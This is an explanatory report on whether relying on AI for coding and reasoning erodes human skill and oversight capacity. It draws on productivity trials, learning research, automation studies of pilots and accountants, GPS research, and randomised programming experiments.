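# Reliance on AI for Programming and Reasoning: Deskilling, Error Detection and Human Oversight

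## What is meant by relying on AI, and how far has it gone?

People rely on an AI system when they hand it mental work they would otherwise do themselves, such as writing a program, solving a problem or reading a medical scan. This reliance spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it has gone furthest in programming. Psychologists, economists, doctors and computer scientists now study whether people who rely on AI keep their skills, whether beginners still acquire those skills, and whether anyone notices when the AI is wrong. Society also has to work out how the people who supervise automated work will learn the trade. The evidence, much of it from 2025 and 2026, conflicts, partly because researchers use "reliance" to mean several different things.

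A case from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude family of AI models, helps to distinguish them. *When AI builds itself* describes how a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce a new model. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude went through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would normally take two to three days.

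The company got better output, a working fix days sooner, but a count of fixed bugs won't show whether the engineer is better or worse off. Someone with ten years of fault-finding experience who now passes every such fault to Claude may become less able to find them, which would be lost skill. A first-year engineer has little of this skill to lose. But engineers learn what the obscure flags do by being stuck on them for two or three days, and a newcomer who skips those days may never learn, which would be a skill never gained. Claude may also have blamed the wrong flag, so that the "fix" merely hid the crash. If the engineer approved it anyway, that is an error accepted, which can happen even to someone whose own skills are intact.

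### Terms

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI available. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does the same kind of task without it, and researchers usually treat it as the measure of retained skill. People can do well with the AI and badly without it. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), describes such people as "borrowing skills from the AI".

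Cognitive offloading means using an aid, such as a notebook or an AI, to reduce one's own mental work. People have done this since ancient times, and it is often sensible. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human capability, distinguishes offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. An accountant who uses a calculator is offloading sums, while a child who uses one when learning to multiply is also offloading the practice needed to learn.

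Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a person practises it less. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Researchers have to know what people could do before they used AI to show that deskilling has happened. One study, for example, showed that experienced endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths without AI once they had begun to use it routinely. Evidence of never-skilling requires a comparison with people who learned the same skill without AI.

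Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and one's own judgment or a check would have done better. Trusting a wrong answer is not over-reliance if no available check would have caught the error. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence. Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for a more thorough deference, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Designers can counter over-reliance with cognitive forcing, which makes users think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, although users liked it less.

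Oversight capacity is people's ability to understand, check and correct what AI systems produce. A person, a team or a country can have it or lack it. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a complaint about oversight capacity, and someone could make it even after a month of excellent output.

### How researchers test for lost skill

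Researchers usually test for lost skill with a withdrawal experiment. They randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same task without it. Without random assignment, weaker or busier people might choose the AI more often, and their lower scores would then look like its effect. The informative comparison is between people who have just lost the AI and people who practised without it. A drop from assisted to unassisted scores is little evidence of lost skill, because almost anyone does worse when a good tool is taken away.

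A withdrawal experiment can establish a short-term difference. Riva and colleagues describe experiments with 1,222 participants in which the assistance lasted about ten minutes, and most of the evidence in their review covers minutes to weeks. They also point out that people who abruptly lose an assistant may do badly because they lose interest or because their routine has changed. Testing again a week later would help with that problem, but it would not show much about what happens over years, which is what people worry about. A deficit that appears after ten minutes might vanish with an afternoon's practice or build up over a decade of daily use, and the experiment is equally compatible with both.

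Outages can show how people work when AI help is withdrawn. One company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, and the assistant was occasionally out of service. Tsipursky (2026) notes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that during those outages, agents who had worked with the assistant kept some of their productivity gains. This evidence comes from one kind of work in one firm, and an outage is not a randomised trial. But it comes from real jobs, and it runs against the expectation that AI help always leaves people less capable.

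Because every study uses its own test, researchers often convert results into an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In Anthropic's trial of 52 developers, those who learned a new programming library with AI averaged about 50% on a later quiz, and those who learned it without AI averaged 67%, a *d* of 0.74. The 17-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 23 points (17 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.74). If individual scores had varied twice as widely, the same gap would have given a *d* of only 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.74 means that about 77% of the group without AI scored above the AI group's average. With 26 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and the usual approximation gives a plausible range of roughly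 0.2 to 1.3.

### How much work people now hand over

Programmers have had some automatic help for decades. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to IntelliSense, a 1996 feature of Microsoft's Visual Basic that suggested names as the programmer typed. GitHub Copilot, from 2021, could propose whole functions. From 2023, editors such as Cursor let programmers describe a change in conversation and review the result before applying it. Coding agents, which arrived in 2024 and 2025, were a larger change. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, a coding agent edits files, runs programs and carries out a software task in many steps, stopping when it has finished or needs a person.

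Anthropic is an extreme case, and because it sells Claude, it has an interest in reporting heavy use. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that went into Anthropic's own systems. By May 2026 the share had passed 80%. In September it was over 90%, according to the stock-market prospectus quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Research is following more slowly. The company estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In Anthropic's own account, one employee said it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself".

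Anthropic reported that its typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 was 8 times the 2024 level, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity because lines of code measure quantity. The prospectus puts average daily output per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Part of the jump may be due to the use of an average, which a few engineers running very many agents can raise far above a typical engineer's output.

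These numbers measure who writes the code, but for oversight it probably matters more how much of it anyone reads. Michels and colleagues reserve the term "vibe coding", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, for work in which the developer checks that a program runs but does not read the code. Following a distinction by the programmer Simon Willison, they exclude code that an AI wrote in full but a person reviewed, tested and understood. By this definition, a company could have AI write nearly all its code without vibe coding. One developer in their sample, an extreme case, described running about a hundred agents on a single project without stopping to read what they produced.

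Outside the AI companies, the shift is smaller but quick. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 37% of respondents to the site's April 2026 survey used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. Daily use was 40% among developers, 52% among software architects, 50% among senior executives, 38% among students and 28% among academic researchers. Our World in Data, which republishes figures from the site's annual survey, cautions that respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors are more likely to see the questions. The exact size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though there is little doubt that daily use has risen.

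Delegation also changes the work that remains. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, with 95 answering both times. About 82% said they spent less time writing code, and effort shifted from creating software towards verifying it. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting an AI's output. Coding agents were just arriving at the time of the surveys, so the shift has very likely gone further since. Outside software, Scientific American cites a 2026 survey of US health-care staff in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

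### Does delegation save time?

People hand work over because they expect to gain by it, and for a while the best-known measurement suggested that some of them were mistaken. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task something like a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, which in practice mostly meant Cursor with the Claude models of the day. The measure was simple:

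change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Forecasts from economists and machine-learning specialists were even further off.

Becker and colleagues deliberately measured time. Other field studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks and found gains, but AI can make code wordier, or lead people to split one task into several, without anyone getting more done. The same objection applies to Anthropic's 45-fold figure. Becker and colleagues did not claim that the slowdown would hold elsewhere or for later models. Their developers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines and had strict standards, and fewer than half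 of the participants had used Cursor before. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI saves time on new code and saves less, or costs time, on old and large projects. That would explain much of the conflicting evidence, though they acknowledge that no study they found was designed to test it.

The 19% figure is out of date for current tools. In August 2025 METR began a new study with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that it did not trust the results. Returning developers appeared to be 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no change. The larger problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part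 said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it accepts made this problem worse, and developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long a given task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its raw figures, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the ones that dropped out.

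Other methods give larger but less reliable estimates. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven of its own technical staff appear to have finished agent-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster, though METR treats this range as an upper bound on the real gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of three times, but only 1.4 to 2 times when it asked about the value of the work produced. Gains in speed can exceed gains in value because people can use AI to do many tasks quickly that were not worth doing before. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep the tools for that month, though METR regards this as weak evidence.

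None of this measures skill. A developer who refuses to work without AI may still be able to. One participant in the second trial avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand because AI could finish them in two. Another compared working unaided to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests inconvenience rather than inability. But the refusals make it harder to find out whether skills are fading, because a withdrawal experiment needs volunteers who will work without AI. If the heaviest users stay away, researchers will measure the retained skill of the people who rely on AI least.

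## Why would handing work to a machine weaken a skill?

Because withdrawal experiments are short, much of the worry about long-term skill loss rests on theories of how people learn and on what happened when earlier machines took over human work. Psychologists have proposed several ways delegation could weaken a skill, and at least one way it could build a skill. The remedy depends on which of these is at work. If the problem is lost practice, working by hand for an hour a week might fix it, but people who misjudge how much they know won't see a reason to do that.

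### Less practice and fewer mistakes

The simplest reason is lost practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially their fine adjustment and timing. Unused knowledge also becomes harder to recall. How much people forget depends on how well they learned the skill. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of research on human learning, describes a 1929 experiment in which some people stopped studying a word list once they could recall all of it, while others carried on for twice as many rounds. Those who carried on remembered more, up to 28 days later. A programmer who has tracked down a thousand bugs will probably forget less without practice than one who has tracked down ten.

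Delegation also takes away the chance to make mistakes and repair them, and errors during practice often help people learn. In a 1968 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people learned to follow a moving target with a joystick, and some had their movements physically guided by another person. The guided group did better during training. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. In a study of a task closer to debugging, trainees diagnosed faults in a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised on more varied problems made more errors during practice but later solved more new problems.

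Even a wrong guess can help people remember the right answer. People who try to guess which word goes with "whale" almost never think of "mammal", yet they remember the pair better than people who only read it. But difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. A beginner who stares at an error message for two days and then gives up may have learned very little.

### Good performance can hide poor learning

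Soderstrom and Bjork distinguish performance, which a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, from learning, the lasting change that lets someone use a skill later and in new settings. The two can move in opposite directions. In one experiment, people read passages, then either reread them or wrote down what they could remember without being corrected. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled more. After two days and after a week, the people who had tested themselves recalled more, although they had recalled only about 70% of the passage in practice.

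One theory in the review explains this by proposing that each memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it connects to everything else the person knows. Practice adds the most storage strength when retrieval is hard. If so, seeing an answer on the screen before trying to think of one should add little storage strength. This last point is an inference, since these experiments predate chatbots and many used word lists or simple movements.

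Learners are bad at judging how well they are learning. In one survey, 93% of students thought that studying something in a single block taught them more than spreading the study out, which contradicts hundreds of experiments. British postal workers who learned to type postcodes in short, spread-out sessions retained the skill better than colleagues who practised for hours a day, but were less satisfied with their training because they felt they were falling behind. In another study, people learned to recognise painters' styles, and most still preferred the less effective study schedule even after taking a test on which they had done worse with it. If working with AI gives people the same feeling of fluency, they may not notice that they are losing a skill.

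People who are used to getting an answer in seconds may also give up sooner on a problem that takes an hour. In the ten-minute experiments that Riva and colleagues describe, people who had just lost their assistant gave up more often. This is a loss of willingness rather than ability, but it could do lasting harm if it became a habit, because people get little practice from problems they abandon.

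### What people can learn from an AI

People can learn by watching, though the argument so far assumes that they learn nothing from work a machine does for them. Soderstrom and Bjork give the example of a bus passenger who learns the route to work without ever driving it, and shows this only when they have to drive. A programmer who watches a coding agent find a bug might learn the method in the same way.

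An AI can also supply good examples, explain them and comment on the user's own attempts. The customer-support assistant was trained on text by the firm's top performers, and Riva and colleagues report that it helped newer agents gain competence faster. That may be why agents kept some of their gains during outages. Studies of students provide more direct evidence. In a randomised trial with 194 physics undergraduates, students learned more in less time from an AI tutor built on established teaching principles than from an interactive class. In another study, ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' unassisted test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. A week later, the gain persisted, and students who had asked the AI to explain concepts were ahead of those who had asked it to write for them.

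### A simple model of skill

A toy model can show how practice and forgetting might combine. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers do not come from data. Let skill run from 0 (none) to 1 (full mastery), and suppose that:

next month's skill = 0.9 × this month's skill + 0.1 × share of work done by hand

Each month a person loses a tenth of their skill and gains up to 0.1 through practice. An expert at 1.0 who does everything by hand loses 0.1, regains 0.1 and stays put. If the expert starts doing only 30% of the work by hand, skill falls to 0.93 after one month (0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.3), to 0.87 after two and to about 0.50 after twelve. After *n* months the general result is:

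skill = share by hand + (starting skill − share by hand) × 0.9ⁿ

| Share of work done by hand | Expert after 12 months (starts at 1.0) | Novice after 12 months (starts at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0% | 0.28 | 0.00 |

When both do 30% of the work by hand, the expert's skill falls towards 0.30 and the novice's rises towards it. Anyone who remembers how good the expert used to be can at least see the decline. The novice improves every month, and would look like a success to an employer who had no fully practised novice, at 0.72, for comparison.

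The largest omission is that people can learn from the AI. Suppose that a task done with AI teaches *k* times as much as the same task done by hand. Effective practice is then the share done by hand plus *k* times the rest. If *k* is 0.5 and the person does 30% by hand, effective practice is 0.65 (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), and after a year the expert is at 0.75 and the novice at 0.47. If *k* is 1, delegation causes no loss of skill. If *k* is above 1, as the physics trial suggests it could be with a good tutor, the novice learns faster with AI than without it. Much of the disagreement about AI and skill is about the size of *k*, which is presumably close to zero for someone who pastes in an answer without reading it.

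The model also uses the share of work done by hand, but the amount may matter more. A programmer who uses AI to complete three times as many tasks, and does 30% of them by hand, does nearly as many by hand as before (3 × 0.3 = 0.9). The model also gives the same result for an expert whose skill has fallen to 0.50 and a novice whose skill has risen to 0.50. According to the two-strengths theory, the expert should regain skill much faster than the novice gains it, because learning stays stored after it becomes harder to recall.

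### Bainbridge's ironies

The model doesn't cover the moment when a person has to take work back from the machine, which is where Bainbridge saw the danger. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers of such systems often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers did not know how to automate, particularly watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

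A process that needs a person to take over is probably behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, who can't tell whether the swings on the dial come from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in a sudden emergency.

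Monitoring a machine is also difficult. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if designers installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the person monitoring it cannot check those decisions as they happen.

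Bainbridge also reported a concern about never-skilling, in which the next generation never acquires the skill, decades before it became a worry about programmers. Former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of the day, so the industry relied on skills that their successors would have no chance to learn. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, though nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

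The paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and its strength depends on which work comes back to people. Where a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, Bainbridge accepted that it should do so automatically. Anthropic's crashing training jobs also fit the argument poorly, because the AI dealt with the obscure fault, the kind of case Bainbridge expected to fall to the operator. If AI systems keep taking the hardest cases, people's lack of practice will matter less for getting the work done, but someone still has to judge whether the fix is right, and that also takes skill.

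### Airline pilots

Airline pilots are good subjects for testing these ideas because they have spent long careers supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. A copilot working with the researchers carried out orders but gave no advice.

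The pilots could still fly by hand, mostly holding their course, height and speed, although only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. During the arrival, they strayed from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying fully by hand and in 1 of 48 on autopilot, but the automation setting made no statistically significant difference in that phase. They were rustier in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing.

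The thinking tasks went much worse. Without the flight computer, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill all 16 had considerable early training in but none still practised. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, three went below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one of the 16 made no error of this kind. Pilots flying this way have to keep track in their heads of where they are and what comes next, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

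Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed or climbed until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. The pilots noticed the error but did badly at working out what it was and what to do about it. Someone who supervises an AI could have the same trouble. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

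Attention may explain part of the difference between pilots. Those whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose the skill when they let their minds drift instead of following along while the computer navigates. This is plausible, but the study had 16 pilots and did not experimentally vary their attention, so it is equally possible that weaker pilots drift more.

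The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and no record of how well these pilots had navigated years before, so it can't establish how much skill they had lost. A 1971 study partly fills this gap. It trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying and tested them four months later. Their hand skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. Together, the two results are decent evidence that thinking skills fade faster than hand skills. This is a concern for programmers, whose work depends almost entirely on thinking skills.

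### The accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gives a smaller example from desk work. It describes a Finnish IT services company that had used a specialised program for more than a decade to account for its clients' fixed assets, such as equipment. The program calculated how much value each asset lost per year under complicated Finnish rules and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that automated much less of this work.

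The accountants had trusted the old program, with good reason, since neither auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports. One said you could rely on it "even though you would not always understand everything". When the company planned the change, the accountants could not say which features the new system would need, because they didn't know everything the old one did. One feature the company left out as a luxury turned out to be a required accounting step. Nobody performed it for two years, and the accountants found out only when the balance sheets didn't match.

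This study provides only limited evidence that automation makes workers forget their jobs, though people often cite it as proof. Scientific American, for instance, reports that the accountants "had forgotten how to do several routine work tasks". Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, but only three had used both systems, and one of those was the manager. Of the two accountants, one had lost a skill she once had (deskilling), and the other had never done the work by hand (never-skilling). The study relied on their own accounts and did not test their abilities.

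The study is more useful as evidence of how a loss of skill can stay hidden and how people can recover from it. While the program worked, neither the accountants nor their managers had reason to notice a loss. Once it was gone, the accountants rebuilt what they needed by copying its forms into spreadsheets, comparing new calculations with old ones, writing manuals, taking courses and paying the old supplier for advice on the hardest cases. The manager, who was furious about the change, admitted that the team's competence had grown. The damage was therefore repairable, but the repair took considerable time, and the accountants still had the old program's records to learn from.

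Other studies of office software differ on whether it deskills people. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one that found no deskilling from business-planning systems, and another in which workers came to know less about the task but more about the system. That exchange may be reasonable if the system remains in use.

### Satellite navigation and memory

Most people have experienced this with satellite navigation. In the short term, they fairly clearly learn less about a route when they follow GPS. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people who followed GPS afterwards drew worse sketch maps and pointed less accurately to landmarks than people who had used paper maps or spoken directions.

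It is harder to say whether years of GPS use weaken the general ability to find one's way. For *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal had used GPS over their lives, then tested them in virtual mazes without it. Drivers with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory, meaning memory for where things are in relation to landmarks. Thirteen of the 50 returned about three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. Since the heavier users had not thought they had a poor sense of direction, Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that GPS had caused the decline.

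Thirteen people are too few to show whether using GPS weakens navigation skills, and the researchers did not assign them to use GPS or go without it. Topete and colleagues point out that poor or anxious navigators may choose GPS more often. Both explanations could be true if weak navigators rely on GPS, practise less and get worse. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that, among healthy older drivers, heavier GPS users rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests. One explanation the study offers is that these drivers learned to navigate before GPS became common. If so, people who never learned to navigate without GPS have the most to lose.

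A well-known 2011 experiment found that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up later, but Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. They also cite a pooled analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment, and they add that calculators did not erode pupils' mathematical skills. The result for older adults could partly reflect healthier people using more technology, and a general measure of impairment would miss the loss of one particular skill. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that mental aids weaken the mind in general. Margondai and colleagues suggest one reason generative AI might be different, which is that earlier tools took over storage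 and calculation, whereas AI can also take over composing thoughts. They regard this as a hypothesis with early and limited support.

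## Do programmers learn less when AI writes the code?

Researchers can test this by randomly choosing who gets AI help. In three experiments from 2026, people who had more help from AI while coding knew less afterwards about the code they had submitted or the tool they had used. But across studies of programming teaching, students who learned with AI did about as well on exams taken without AI as students who had learned without it.

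### Learning an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio. Trio is a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once, such as fetching a hundred web pages without waiting for each in turn. Programmers have to learn new concepts to use it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

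After a short warm-up without AI, the developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program keep running, and the second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. Half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code so that minor syntax errors would not affect the scores.

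The developers who had AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged about 65%. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper and many summaries give the difference as 17%. Anthropic's summary puts the average for those without AI at 67%, but its chart shows about 65%, which matches the 4.15-point difference. The note on the paper's latest version, from February 2026, lists corrections only to a table of participants and a link.

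The error does not affect the effect size (*d* = 0.74), but with the correct gap, the standard deviation of individual scores is about 21 points rather than 23. If AI made no difference to learning, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one trial in a hundred (p = 0.010). Adjusting for each developer's warm-up time barely changed the result.

Developers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. All 26 finished the second task, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time, but the AI group still knew less about the material.

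The largest gap was in debugging, the skill a person most obviously needs to catch an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI did better because they had more practice at it. They ran into a median of three errors each, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors involved concepts tested in the quiz. For example, a programmer who forgets the keyword "await" when calling a Trio function that can pause gets a warning, and working out what it means teaches them how such functions run. This explanation fits the older research on learning from mistakes, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, and they did not vary the number of errors experimentally.

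Only four of the 52 participants had coded for three years or less, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI did better on average at every level of experience. Most participants could already program, so the trial measured a small case of never-skilling, in which competent developers learned less about a new tool.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. They gave stricter warnings in the second pilot, but about 25% still used it, and participants also used AI on the quiz. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. METR had trouble finding developers who would agree to work without AI, and these pilots suggest that some who do agree will still use it. Hidden AI use in the no-AI group during the learning phase makes the two groups more alike, so researchers who don't monitor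 participants may underestimate AI's effect on learning.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

The AI group's scores varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What the developers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
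| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

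The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the 65% for developers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Many people cite the trial as evidence that AI does no harm to those who use it to understand what they are doing, but that conclusion may not be warranted.

But the trial can't show this, because those twelve were the better-scoring half of the AI group, and the comparison is with everyone in the no-AI group. If scores in the no-AI group followed a bell curve, its better-scoring half would have averaged about 82%.

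The 86% is also the average of just two people, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already knew a similar library might have needed to ask only about concepts, while someone who was lost may have pasted in one error after another. That would explain why the iterative debuggers were both the slowest and the lowest-scoring. In that case, poor understanding led to heavy reliance, rather than the reverse.

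Anthropic says that this part of the analysis does not draw a causal link. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and elite skills, also treats the overall gap between the groups as causal and the differences between patterns as descriptive. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for them.

Other studies have mixed findings on which habits are associated with learning. In *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (2025), participants watched a video about a programming concept and then solved a problem with or without ChatGPT. Both heavy reliance on ChatGPT and very little use of it were associated with smaller gains in knowledge.

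A smaller comparison in the Trio trial suggests that retyping an AI's code doesn't help developers learn. Some developers pasted the code in, and others typed it out line by line. Those who typed it took about as long as the people with no AI, but did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. If developers learn from thinking about the code rather than from typing it, a rule that they must retype it would waste their time.

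The trial may understate how much less people learn when AI writes all their code. The participants knew a quiz was coming. Of the 25 AI users with a screen recording, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and only 16 asked the assistant to write any code. Four asked only for code. Many developers at work have a deadline and no quiz, so they probably ask for fewer explanations.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

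A developer who hasn't learned a library may still understand the program they are responsible for. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students, mostly postgraduates, build zic-zac-zoe, a web version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column.

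Half the students had an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each change. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general help with syntax, in snippets of five lines or fewer. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Balepur and colleagues used a restricted chatbot instead of no AI partly because people in no-AI groups tend to cheat. Their experiment therefore compares two kinds of AI help, one of which leaves students to write most of the code themselves.

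The students had 50 minutes, and nobody told them that questions would follow. Each then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Some questions tested recall, such as which functions the program contained or which of two equivalent snippets was the student's own. Others tested reasoning, such as what a piece of code was for or how a change would affect it. One question asked what would happen if someone renamed the part of the page that shows whose turn it is without changing the rest of the program. The right answer was that the message would stop updating.

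The agent users built more accurate games in less time than the chatbot users, but they scored much lower on the comprehension questions (*d* above 0.8, p below 0.002). The questions differed from person to person, so chatbot users with half-finished games might have been asked easier ones. Balepur and colleagues found little sign of this, since success on the game hardly predicted comprehension once they controlled for background skill and the type of AI.

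It is less clear what the students had lost. The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting what a change would do, which is arguably the closest to what a programmer needs when maintaining a program. Two of the other three types tested recall, and people unsurprisingly remember code better when they wrote it. A programmer can usually look up which functions a file contains. The third type asked what a piece of code was for, and the gap there is more worrying.

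Students who had done well on an earlier quiz about web programming understood their code better with either tool. They also built better games with the chatbot, but with the agent, stronger and weaker students built about equally good games. A teacher or employer could not have told from the finished games alone which agent users understood their code.

### Could they change the code afterwards?

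Comprehension questions are an indirect test, so Balepur and colleagues also asked the students to extend their games. They had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colour the symbols and add a reset button. This time everyone had only the restricted chatbot.

The agent users did about as well as the chatbot users, and perhaps slightly better. This is the comparison that random assignment supports, and it shows no overall harm. The agent users did this despite having to switch to the chatbot with only five minutes to get used to it, while the others had already used it for up to 50 minutes.

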